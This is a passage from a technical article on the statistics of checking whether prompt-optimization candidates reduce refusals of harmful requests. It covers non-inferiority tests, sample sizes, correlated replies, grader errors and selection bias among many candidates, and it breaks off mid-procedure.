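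*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) calls it a classical fallacy to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. A test on a small sample can miss a real change, and even a negligible change can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare the alarm test with a stricter alternative. Let D be the measured drop, s its standard error and m the margin, the largest drop that the developer will tolerate. The two rules are

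- alarm test: accept unless D − 1.645s > m
- non-inferiority test: accept only if D + 1.645s < m

McNemar's test is close to the alarm test with the margin m set to zero. When the data are too uncertain to show whether the drop exceeds the margin, the alarm test accepts the candidate prompt, while the non-inferiority test rejects it. In an example from the paper, the true drop is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The alarm test accepts this harmful update 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority test.

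In a simulation with 512 paired observations, Zhang and colleagues set the true drop at 0.022, just beyond the margin of 0.020. The alarm test released the harmful update in 92.7% of 20,000 trials, and an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.9%. A rule that compared the measured drop with the margin and ignored uncertainty released it in 41.2%. A refusal check involves the same choice between rules, although the simulated scores were not refusals.

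The gap widens when a developer tests several categories separately, such as fraud, weapons and malware. Running an alarm test for each category produces more false alarms overall, and the usual correction makes each alarm harder to trigger. With 32 categories, one of them harmful, the corrected alarm test allowed the update to be released in 99.7% of trials.

A non-inferiority gate needs no such correction if it requires the candidate to pass in every category. An unsafe candidate exceeds the margin in at least one category, where it has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a safe candidate must also pass every test, so its chance of acceptance falls as the number of categories grows.

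### Ruling out a drop larger than the margin

In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse than the current prompt by at least the margin. The developer accepts the candidate only if the data reject this hypothesis. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a new model has some other advantage, such as lower cost, and only has to avoid being meaningfully worse. The test suits prompt optimization well because the candidate already has a higher task score.

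Suppose a developer has fixed a margin of two percentage points and run both prompts on 200 harmful requests, with these results:

| | Candidate refuses | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current prompt refuses** | 194 | 4 |
| **Current prompt fails** | 1 | 1 |

The current prompt refuses 198 requests, or 99%, and the candidate refuses 195, or 97.5%. The measured drop is 1.5 points, which is within the margin.

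McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the current prompt and the candidate give different results. There are five of these, and four are new failures. If new failures and new successes were equally likely, the chance of at least four new failures would be 6/32, or 19%. The drop is therefore not significant, and an alarm gate accepts the candidate.

The non-inferiority test requires an upper confidence bound on the drop. The Tango interval, a counterpart of the Wilson interval for paired data, is a suitable method. *SafeStart* (2026) uses it for changes in harmful compliance. Its one-sided 95% bound here is about 3.9 points. The data are compatible with no drop, but also with a drop almost twice the margin, so the non-inferiority gate keeps the current prompt.

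The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. On 10,000 requests, 40 new failures and 20 repairs give a p-value below 1%, so the alarm test rejects the candidate. But the measured drop is only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of about 0.3. Both are well below the developer's two-point margin, so the non-inferiority test accepts the candidate.

Singh gives a formula for planning a paired check of this kind. If the prompts truly have the same refusal rate, a share d of requests is discordant and the margin is m, the number of requests for 80% power is about

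n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Singh applies the formula to equivalence tests, which have to rule out a large change in either direction and need somewhat more data for the same power. The formula is correct without adjustment for a safety gate, which only has to rule out a drop.

| Margin | 2% of requests discordant | 4% of requests discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 310 | about 620 |
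| 1 point | about 1,240 | about 2,470 |
| 0.5 points | about 4,950 | about 9,890 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests needed. A true drop smaller than the margin also raises that number, because the test then has to detect the smaller difference between the drop and the margin. With a two-point margin and a true drop of one point, the developer needs about as many requests as with a one-point margin and no drop.

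A check with too few requests may be unable to pass any candidate prompt. With 200 requests and no repairs, a single new failure pushes the upper bound above two points. With 50 requests, the bound is above five points even if both prompts refuse everything, so a two-point gate would reject every candidate. In Zhang and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments on real data, every run returned the existing model because the test had too little power.

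Keeping the current prompt is a sensible default because it cannot cause a drop. But if every candidate is rejected, the developer learns only that the check is too small. The comparisons in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* show how precise a large paired check can be. With 953 results, even four new failures and no repairs would put the upper bound on the drop just below one percentage point. All of the paper's safety comparisons passed an equivalence test with a margin of three percentage points.

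### Choosing the margin

The margin is a judgment about how much additional harm the developer will accept in return for a better product, so no formula can determine it. For example, if a product receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a one-point margin allows up to 100 more of them to succeed.

How strict a margin is depends on the current prompt's failure rate. A three-point margin, a common choice in the studies above, may be reasonable when the current prompt fails 20% of a set of hard requests, but it allows the failure rate to quadruple when the current prompt fails 1%. A developer with a very safe prompt may prefer to state the limit as a ratio, for example that failures must not double, and convert it to points before the test. For a prompt that fails 1% of requests, that limit is a one-point margin, and testing it takes well over a thousand requests if the discordant share is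 2%.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows one way to justify a margin for acceptable loss. It compares code-writing models stored at different levels of precision and accepts a loss of up to three points, about 16 of 542 tasks. The smallest gain from moving to the next larger model was 5.2 points, so the accepted loss is smaller than a difference that would lead users to choose a larger model. The study then checks other margins and reaches the same verdicts from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, and in a separate test two of the adjusted p-values were 0.051, so a slightly looser margin could have changed those results. Checking other margins is worth doing for refusals too, but the justification for the margin carries over less well because a gain in task accuracy doesn't measure how much harm is tolerable.

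The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, in the worked example, someone who wanted to keep the candidate could choose a margin of four points afterwards and report a pass. Singh audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Those claims concern accuracy, but the margin for a refusal claim could be chosen after the results in the same way.

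Measurement noise also limits how small a useful margin can be. *SafeStart* sent 472 harmful requests to unchanged models several times in shuffled order. The models always chose the most likely next word, yet the share of harmful replies shifted by up to 2.75 points, or 13 requests, because of how the hardware groups computations. A developer who wants a one-point margin should first compare repeated runs of the current prompt. If the refusal rate often differs by two points between those runs, a single run of each prompt is not enough.

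The margin is measured against the current prompt, which changes during the search, so small drops can add up over rounds. A fixed upper limit on the failure rate, or a comparison with the original prompt, guards against this.

### A ten-point fall that did not repeat

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how a small refusal check can produce a convincing but unreliable result. They studied three rounds of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, with Qwen3-8B. Self-training changes the model's weights, so the study doesn't show how prompt edits affect refusals. But developers of prompt optimizers face the same problem of measuring refusals before and after a change.

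In the first check, which used 10 harmful requests, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 percentage points, a difference of one request. Noise was a more likely explanation than a real decline because the rate did not fall steadily from round to round. A real decline had seemed plausible because earlier research had reported that self-training weakens safety.

Xu and colleagues then wrote 50 requests in nine categories, including fraud, violence and self-harm, and sampled four replies to each. They ran this check three times on the same saved models, so any difference between runs came from measurement. The table gives the change in refusal rate after two forms of self-training. One keeps answers that match the correct solution (STaR), and the other keeps answers that match the model's majority vote.

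| Training method | First run | Second run (95% interval) | Third run (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 points | −1.0 (−8.5 to +6.5) | −0.5 (−6.8 to +5.8) |
| Majority vote | −1.5 points | −11.5 (−19.6 to −3.4) | −0.5 (−8.0 to +7.0) |

The 10-request result came from STaR, and none of the larger runs reproduced it. The second run for majority vote showed a significant fall of 11.5 points, which could have been published as a safety finding if it had been the only run. The runs before and after it showed almost no change.

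Xu and colleagues calculate that 50 requests could detect a change of 9 to 12 points with 80% power. They therefore don't claim that self-training left refusals intact, only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. Even this bound is less certain than it sounds, because it is based on what the check could probably have detected, and the interval from the second majority-vote run extends to a fall of 19.6 points.

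The two kinds of gate would have disagreed on three of the four results with intervals. An alarm test would have accepted those three, but a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin would have rejected all four. Sampling each request more often would have helped only a little, and Xu and colleagues conclude that a better check needs several times as many requests.

A keyword rule counted a reply as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a refusal phrase. If training had made the model deflect requests politely without such a phrase, the rule would have counted those replies as compliance.

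### Reporting what a test could have detected

A developer can make a non-significant result less misleading by reporting the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true change that the test would find with a stated power. For McNemar's test with 50 shared requests and no repairs, this is a drop of about 13 points at 80% power. The developer could write "no significant drop; the check could reliably detect only drops of 13 points or more", which shows readers how weak the evidence is.

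*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this number for every comparison. The benchmark tests whether agents act only on authorized instructions. Each pair of scenarios contains the same request, which the agent should carry out in one scenario and refuse in the other. For each of ten models and three types of scenario, 45 pairs show whether adding information about authorization changes behaviour. The refusals concern unauthorized actions, such as sending a client's files, not harmful requests in general.

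On the half of each pair that calls for a refusal, the minimum detectable effects range from about 12 to 38 points. Siu and colleagues list the effect as infinite when there are five or fewer discordant pairs. Their test is two-sided, so even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 6.3%, and no result with so few changes could be significant.

In some comparisons, correct refusals fell after the agents received labels showing who wrote each document. These were the three largest drops:

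| Model and scenario | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Change | p-value | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trusted author asks for a forbidden action | 12 | 0 | −26.7 points | below 0.001 | 19.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user asks for a forbidden action | 6 | 1 | −11.1 points | 0.125 | 14.6 points |
| Kimi K2.6, user asks for a forbidden action | 7 | 2 | −11.1 points | 0.180 | 16.3 points |

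An alarm gate would have rejected the first change and accepted the other two, although each of those reduced the agent's refusals by a net five in 45. The last column shows that the test could not reliably detect a true drop of 11 points, so those acceptances mean little.

Siu and colleagues also flag results that are significant but smaller than the minimum detectable effect. A low-power test detects a small change only when chance makes it look large, so its measured size is likely to be exaggerated.

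This calculation of the minimum detectable effect uses the number of discordant pairs in the results, which nobody knows before the test. A developer choosing the size of a safety set therefore has to estimate the discordant share from earlier rounds.

A reported minimum detectable effect depends on the formula used, so the formula is also worth checking. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a study of private information leaked by computer-use agents, gives minimum detectable effects of 11.7 points for 117 scenarios and 17.2 points for 50. It describes the test as a comparison of two proportions, but its numbers match the formula for comparing one measured rate with a known value. With two independent samples of those sizes, the minimum detectable effects would be about 16 and 23 points.

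## Repeated samples, similar requests and grader mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that replies are independent and that the grader is always right. Real checks often break both assumptions. Each run of Xu and colleagues' larger refusal check had 200 replies to only 50 requests. If a model complies once with a request for a phishing email, it will probably comply when it gets the same request again, so the second reply adds little information.

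### What a repeated reply is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones collected:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of replies and m is the number of replies per request. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike the outcomes for one request are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes for different requests, and 1 if they are always the same. With 50 requests, four replies to each and ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is

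200 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 200 / 3.4 ≈ 59

Candidates with the same failure rate can have very different values of ρ. If a candidate has a 2% chance of failing each request, ρ is 0 and 200 replies count as 200 observations. If it always fails 2% of requests and never fails the others, ρ is 1 and the replies count as only 50. If it fails 2.5% of requests 80% of the time and never fails the rest, ρ is about 0.8. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a failed request will fail again, so a developer can estimate it by rerunning the failures.

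Suppose all 200 replies are refusals. Treating them as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, while using an effective sample size of 59 gives 5.0%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the exact formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary between requests. With ρ = 0.8, that model gives a bound of 4.2%. However, ρ can't be estimated from a sample with no failures. A developer who has no estimate from elsewhere can count the 50 requests instead of the 200 replies, which gives a bound of 5.8% that holds for any ρ.

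### Paraphrases and templates

The same formula applies to similar requests. Many safety sets contain several paraphrases of one request, or a template such as "explain how to make X" filled in with different words. Each group of related requests is a cluster, and m is the number of requests in it.

Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. A developer who writes 20 templates and fills in each one 25 times has 500 requests. With ρ = 0.1, they give about as much information as 147 independent requests, and with ρ = 0.5, only about 38. If the developer also samples several replies to each request, the template is still the cluster, because all the replies to requests made from it are related.

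### More replies or more requests

For a fixed number of replies, new requests give more information than repeats whenever ρ is above zero. The table shows the effective sample size for 200 replies.

| Design | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests, 1 reply each | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 requests, 2 replies each | 167 | 133 | 111 |
| 50 requests, 4 replies each | 125 | 80 | 59 |
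| 20 requests, 10 replies each | 71 | 36 | 24 |

Repeated sampling also helps only up to a limit. With 50 requests and ρ = 0.8, even unlimited replies per request give no more information than 50/0.8, or about 63, independent observations.

Sampling several replies per request makes sense when new requests are expensive, for instance because an expert has to write them. If a new request costs c times as much as one more reply, the best number of replies per request is about √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]. With ρ = 0.8, three replies per request are worthwhile only if a new request costs about 36 times as much as one more reply.

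Repeated samples help more when the developer compares two prompts on the same requests, because pairing already removes much of the variation between requests. Part of the remaining variation is chance differences between replies, which averaging reduces. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of variation on tests of task accuracy and found that chance variation between answers was typically larger in paired comparisons. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on a coding benchmark, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from chance differences between answers.

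A current prompt and a lightly edited candidate may be similarly close, although Wang did not measure refusals. The earlier plan for a one-point margin with 2% discordant requests needed 1,240 requests. In the best case, where all the disagreement between the two prompts is due to chance, four replies per request would reduce that to about 310 requests, but each prompt would still need 1,240 replies.

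Entering repeated replies to the same request into McNemar's test as separate pairs is an error. If a candidate starts to fail one request and the developer samples that request five times, the test counts five new failures and returns a p-value of 3.1%, although only one request has changed. The developer can avoid this by averaging the replies for each request and comparing the averages.

### Two units of analysis in the Claude 2 model card

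A report has to state whether it counts requests or responses. According to Kaur, for the 2023 Claude 2 model card Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 requests at temperature 1, or 1,640 in all, but counted failures by request and flagged four requests. The earlier interval of 0.33% to 3.09% therefore describes the share of requests, not responses.

Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment requires the share of responses that were harmful, which readers cannot calculate from the card. If one harmful response was enough to flag a request, the four flagged requests could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses. Dividing the four flagged requests by 1,640 would mix requests with responses and give the lowest possible figure. According to the card, about half the sampled responses to one flagged request were affected,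 which suggests that responses to the same request are substantially correlated.

The share of requests that fail at least once also rises with the number of samples. A request that fails 10% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five tries. A developer who uses this measure to compare two prompts therefore needs to sample equally often under both. The measure can be more relevant if attackers can resend a request until it works.

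### Clustered standard errors

The effective sample size formula needs a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation directly from the results:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, each s is the score of one reply, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different replies in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

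If a check samples four replies to each of 50 requests and finds four failures, the measured failure rate is 2% and the ordinary standard error is about one percentage point. If all four failures come from a single request, the clustered standard error is two points, the same as for 50 independent replies. If they come from four different requests, the clustered standard error is about one point.

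Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests of task performance. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

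Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters, comparing models on the same questions, and calculating power before the test. In one invented example, two models answer 198 questions, and raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to about 4.2 points. Miller also suggests replacing sampled answers with the model's probability for each possible first word, but this suits multiple-choice tests better than refusals, because a model can open with an apology and then comply.

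Later guidance still treats the request, not the reply, as the independent unit. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered errors for repeated samples. In 2026, the job-search company Indeed tested several ways to calculate confidence intervals. It recommends the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples requests together with all their replies. In simulations with 200 requests and five replies to each, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a normal approximation based on each request's average.

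If the budget allows, Indeed suggests three or five runs per input, but the benefit depends on ρ. In its simulation ρ was about 0.025, and five runs cut the width of the interval by 53%. With ρ = 0.8, five runs would cut it by only 8%. Like the ordinary formula, clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap work poorly when the failure rate is near zero, so a refusal check with few or no failures still needs an exact bound based on the number of requests, or a model such as the beta-binomial.

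### The same request on different runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and a temperature of zero removes it. Replies can still differ at temperature zero, as they did in the repeated *SafeStart* runs, because a small rounding difference in the hardware can change one word and everything after it.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often refusals change when the same request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs.

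| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These rates overstate how often a pass/fail result would change, because some changes were between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests changed label. With only two labels, this fell to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% if it counted as refusal. The models are also small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

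Unstable requests were concentrated in certain categories. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies received the same label, but this happened with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Results on a safety set with many borderline requests will therefore vary more between runs than results on a set of blatant requests.

Larsen recommends taking several samples per request at higher temperatures to make the majority label reliable. Using the majority label is a poor rule for a gate on the failure rate. A request that fails 30% of the time would fail a majority vote of three only 22% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time would almost always pass. A user who sends the request once still faces its original failure rate, so the developer should average the labels across samples instead.

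Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise in the check, unless the product also runs at zero. A model that complies with a request 30% of the time at temperature 1 may refuse it every time at temperature 0, and the check would then miss the compliance. Repeats at temperature zero also add very little information, because most of them produce the same outcome.

Graders can also label the same text differently between runs. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, yet the grader gave mixed labels to 9 of them. Llama 3.1 gave identical text for 643 requests, and the grader gave mixed labels to 1. Larsen ran this grader at its default temperature, which probably added to the variation.

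Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that graders' verdicts on the same case can vary even at temperature zero. They had five models judge each record of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe three times. Two runs disagreed on 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The larger GPT-5.6-sol was no steadier than the small models, at 6.3%. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so plain refusals may cause less disagreement.

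Weng and colleagues also reworded the grading policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than simple repetition did. A developer should therefore keep the grader's instructions and model version fixed during a search, and regrade the current prompt's replies whenever either changes.

### How grader errors reduce power

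Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of refusals. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is

0.90p + 0.02(1 − p)

A true rate of 1% appears as 2.9%, and a true rate of 2% appears as 3.8%. The gap between the two prompts shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.88, and the false flags add noise. The formula for comparing two separate samples then gives the following requirements for 80% power.

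| Grader | Measured rates | Requests per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1.0% and 2.0% | about 1,820 |
| Misses 10% of harmful replies | 0.9% and 1.8% | about 2,030 |
| Wrongly flags 2% of refusals | 3.0% and 4.0% | about 4,310 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 2.9% and 3.8% | about 5,100 |

False flags cause most of the error in the measured failure rate because refusals are much more common than failures. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 69% of the flagged replies are actually refusals. False flags also make a strict gate unusable, because even a candidate that never fails would have only a 0.2% chance of getting no flags on 299 requests.

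Removing the false flags by hand can take little work. If a careful person reviews only the flagged replies and removes the false flags, the requirement falls by about 3,000 requests per prompt, to about 2,030. In a comparison of that size, the person would read about 135 replies in total.

A developer can also correct the measured rate with a formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it for accuracy, and for failures it becomes

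true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and f is the share of refusals that it wrongly flags. A measured rate of 2.88% becomes (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost power, because dividing by 0.88 enlarges the noise along with the difference.

The developer also has to estimate s and f from hand-labelled replies. With 200 labelled refusals, the standard error of f is about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate the developer wants to measure. This uncertainty matters most when the developer is certifying a single candidate, because in a comparison f cancels out if the grader makes the same errors on both prompts' replies.

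### When the candidate's wording changes the grader's errors

A candidate can change the style of replies as well as their content. Suppose it tells the model to begin every reply with a note of caution, and the grader tends to mistake such notes for refusals. The grader now catches only 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags only 1% of refusals. If the candidate's true failure rate is 2%, its measured rate is

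0.60 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% ≈ 2.2%

The current prompt fails 1% of the time and has a measured rate of 2.9%. The candidate fails 2% of the time but has a lower measured rate, so it looks safer. Testing more requests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, because the candidate's measured rate would stay lower. Conversely, under a keyword rule like the one Xu and colleagues used, a candidate could seem less safe because it made the model refuse more tactfully.

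Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data on task accuracy. Two models answered biology questions, and the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model. In prompt optimization, this means labelling some replies from both the current prompt and the candidate.

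For refusals this takes a lot of labeling, because a candidate that fails 1% of the time produces only about ten harmful replies in 1,000. Reviewing only the replies the grader flagged doesn't help, because they don't include the harmful ones it missed. One way to get more harmful replies is to remove the candidate's safety instructions but keep its style instructions, then label the harmful replies it produces. This shows how well the grader recognizes harm in that style, if the harmful replies resemble those the full candidate would produce.

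## Choosing among many candidates in one round

The error rates so far describe a check on one candidate, but an optimizer often has many. MIPROv2, for example, starts with 18 candidate instructions on its "heavy" setting. Testing more candidates makes at least one false pass more likely. If the optimizer then returns the passing candidate with the best task score, it may favour unsafe candidates that passed.

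### False passes across candidates

Suppose a developer requires a clean result on 50 harmful requests. A candidate that fails 5% of the time passes with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. If 20 such candidates take the check and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ ≈ 0.80

With five candidates the chance is 33%, and with 100 it is nearly 100%.

In practice the errors are correlated. The optimizer usually sends every candidate the same requests, and the candidates are rewrites of one prompt, so they tend to fail on the same requests. If the safety set contains none of those requests, all the candidates pass. The table shows the effect for 20 candidates that each fail on 5% of requests. In the middle row, half of each candidate's failures are on requests that all 20 fail, and the other half are on unrelated requests.

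| Failures that the candidates share | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass when any does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.9 |
| Half | 28% | 5.5 |
| All | 7.7% | 20 |

The average number of false passes is 1.5 in every row. When candidates share requests, fewer rounds have a false pass, but those rounds let through more unsafe candidates. This usually helps a developer who will deploy only one prompt, because one false pass can do as much damage as twenty if the optimizer returns that candidate. But the developer can't rely on this benefit without knowing how much the candidates' failures overlap.

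### Task scores can favour the unsafe candidates

Real pools contain both better and worse candidates. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates fail on 5% of requests and the other 70 fail on 1%. If passing the check requires no failures in 50 requests, about 2.3 of the worse group and 42 of the better group pass on average. Only about 5% of the passing candidates are from the worse group, so the check seems to have worked well.

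The optimizer doesn't pick a passing candidate at random, however. It picks the one with the best task score. Instructions such as "always give a complete answer" could plausibly raise task scores and lower refusals together. If every candidate in the worse group outscores every candidate in the better group, the optimizer returns an unsafe prompt whenever at least one of the 30 passes. With independent errors, this happens with probability

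1 − (1 − 0.077)³⁰ ≈ 0.91

The effect is smaller when the groups' task scores overlap. In the next table, scores within each group follow a bell curve, and the advantage is measured in standard deviations of that curve.

| Average task advantage of the worse group | Chance that the returned prompt is from the worse group |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 27% |
| 2 standard deviations | 61% |
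| Always higher | 91% |

If most candidates differ by about two points of accuracy, an advantage of only two points for unsafe candidates raises the risk that the optimizer returns an unsafe one from 5% to 27%. The share of unsafe candidates among those that pass the check is therefore a poor guide to that risk.

Replacing the gate with a penalty leaves the same weakness. Suppose that the worse group in the same pool scores exactly three points higher on the task. If the score is A − λF with λ = 1, the true score of these candidates is one point lower, because their failure rate is four points higher. But the optimizer uses only measured failure rates, and on 50 requests each failure lowers the score by two points. A candidate from the worse group with at most one failure therefore beats every candidate from the better group. Among 30 candidates from the worse group, at least one almost always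 has so few failures, so the optimizer returns an unsafe prompt more than 99.9% of the time.

Raising λ to 10 lowers this only to 91%, the same as for the gate. A larger λ can't make up for a safety set that is too small, because a candidate with a clean result gets no penalty at any λ and is still chosen for its higher task score.

### How much of the winner's score is luck

The winner's curse inflates the best of several scores. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is worse when many candidates are close.

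Suppose first that K candidates all have the same true score. Each measured score equals the true score plus an independent error from a bell curve with standard error e. Each score is correct on average, but the developer looks at the highest one, which has the largest error. That error is κ × e on average, where κ (kappa) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard bell curve.

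| Candidates, K | κ | Average overstatement if e is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

Now let the true scores vary as well, with standard deviation s. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so on average the winner leads the average candidate by κ√(s² + e²). Only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. The rest is luck, and on average the winner's score is too high by

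κe² / √(s² + e²)

With 16 candidates, e = 2 points and s = 1 point, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by 4.0 points. Its true lead is 0.8 points, and the other 3.2 points are luck.

Hu and Tang (2026) derive this result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for systems that rewrite their own instructions. In their experiments on task accuracy, the winner's lead shrank on new items by about the predicted amount. They separate each candidate's own error from the error that all candidates share, such as when an easy set of test items raises every score equally. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins and averages zero on new items, so e includes only the candidates' own errors.

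Requiring the winner to beat the current prompt can increase the overstatement. Hu and Tang give the example of a single candidate that is truly one standard error worse than the current prompt. Its measured change is correct on average. But if the developer accepts it only when it appears better, which happens 16% of the time, the accepted measurements overstate the change by 1.5 standard errors on average.

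The bell curve is a poor approximation for rare failures, because a measured failure rate can't fall below zero. Suppose that 20 candidates each fail 2% of the time and each receives 50 requests. If their errors are independent, at least one candidate will almost certainly show no failures, so its measured failure rate will be 0% instead of 2%.

The winning prompt's score can be biased even if no model was trained on the test data. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, stress that comparing several prompts on the same labelled data is enough. They recommend using 10–20% of the data to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose among them, and 20–30% only to measure the final choice. Their subject is labelling text, but the last portion serves the same purpose as an audit set of harmful requests.

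A developer can also estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts with a simple starting prompt on the task of recognizing toxic comments. They scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy across eight groups of comments. The best prompt gained 1.9 points. They then resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. Chance alone produced an average largest gain of 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's 1.9.

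On another task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points when chance alone would give 1.4, so not every gain is an artifact of selection. These results are for classification accuracy, but a developer could apply the same method to refusal rates if the candidates produced enough failures to resample.

### Correcting in the right direction

The standard remedy for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any error across N tests below 5% by running each test at a level of 5%/N. Whether the correction makes a refusal check safer depends on which kind of error the test limits.

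A certifying test passes a candidate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit, so the 5% level limits false passes. With 20 candidates, the corrected level is 0.25%, which makes passing harder and false passes rarer. For example, if a single candidate has no failures in 50 requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. For the bounds on all 20 candidates to hold together with 95% probability, the bound for the same result has to rise to 11.3%.

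In an alarm test, the significance level limits false alarms, so the correction for multiple candidates makes an alarm harder to trigger and lets more unsafe candidates through. The table shows the effect on McNemar's test with 50 shared requests and no repairs.

| Test level | New failures needed for an alarm | Chance of passing a candidate that newly fails 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 43% |
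| 0.25% (corrected for 20 candidates) | 9 | 94% |

A developer who adds the correction to an alarm gate as a precaution would therefore make the gate much less safe. Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 categories had the same problem.

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the candidates' errors are related, so the candidates can share a safety set. Suppose several of 100 candidates are above the limit. Each of these has at most a 0.05% chance of a false pass, and the chance that at least one passes can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary when the candidates' failures overlap heavily. If all 100 fail exactly the same requests, the chance of any false pass is at most 0.05%.

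Zrnic and Fithian note that these simultaneous bounds remain valid for whichever candidate the developer selects. They also propose a less strict method, the zoom correction, which adjusts mainly for the winner's close competitors. If the winner is far ahead, its interval is almost as narrow as if there had been only one candidate. But the method assumes that the developer picks the winner using the same scores that the interval describes. This condition isn't met when the optimizer selects on task accuracy and the developer needs a bound on refusal failures. Selecting on a penalty score meets the condition, but the interval then describes the combined score rather than the failure rate.

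### Certify first, then choose

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general procedure, designed for choosing settings of prediction systems, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it applies a label. For a refusal check, the steps are as follows.

1. Fix the list of N candidates, the limit on the failure rate and the permitted error δ (delta), such as 5%. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its failure rate is above the limit.
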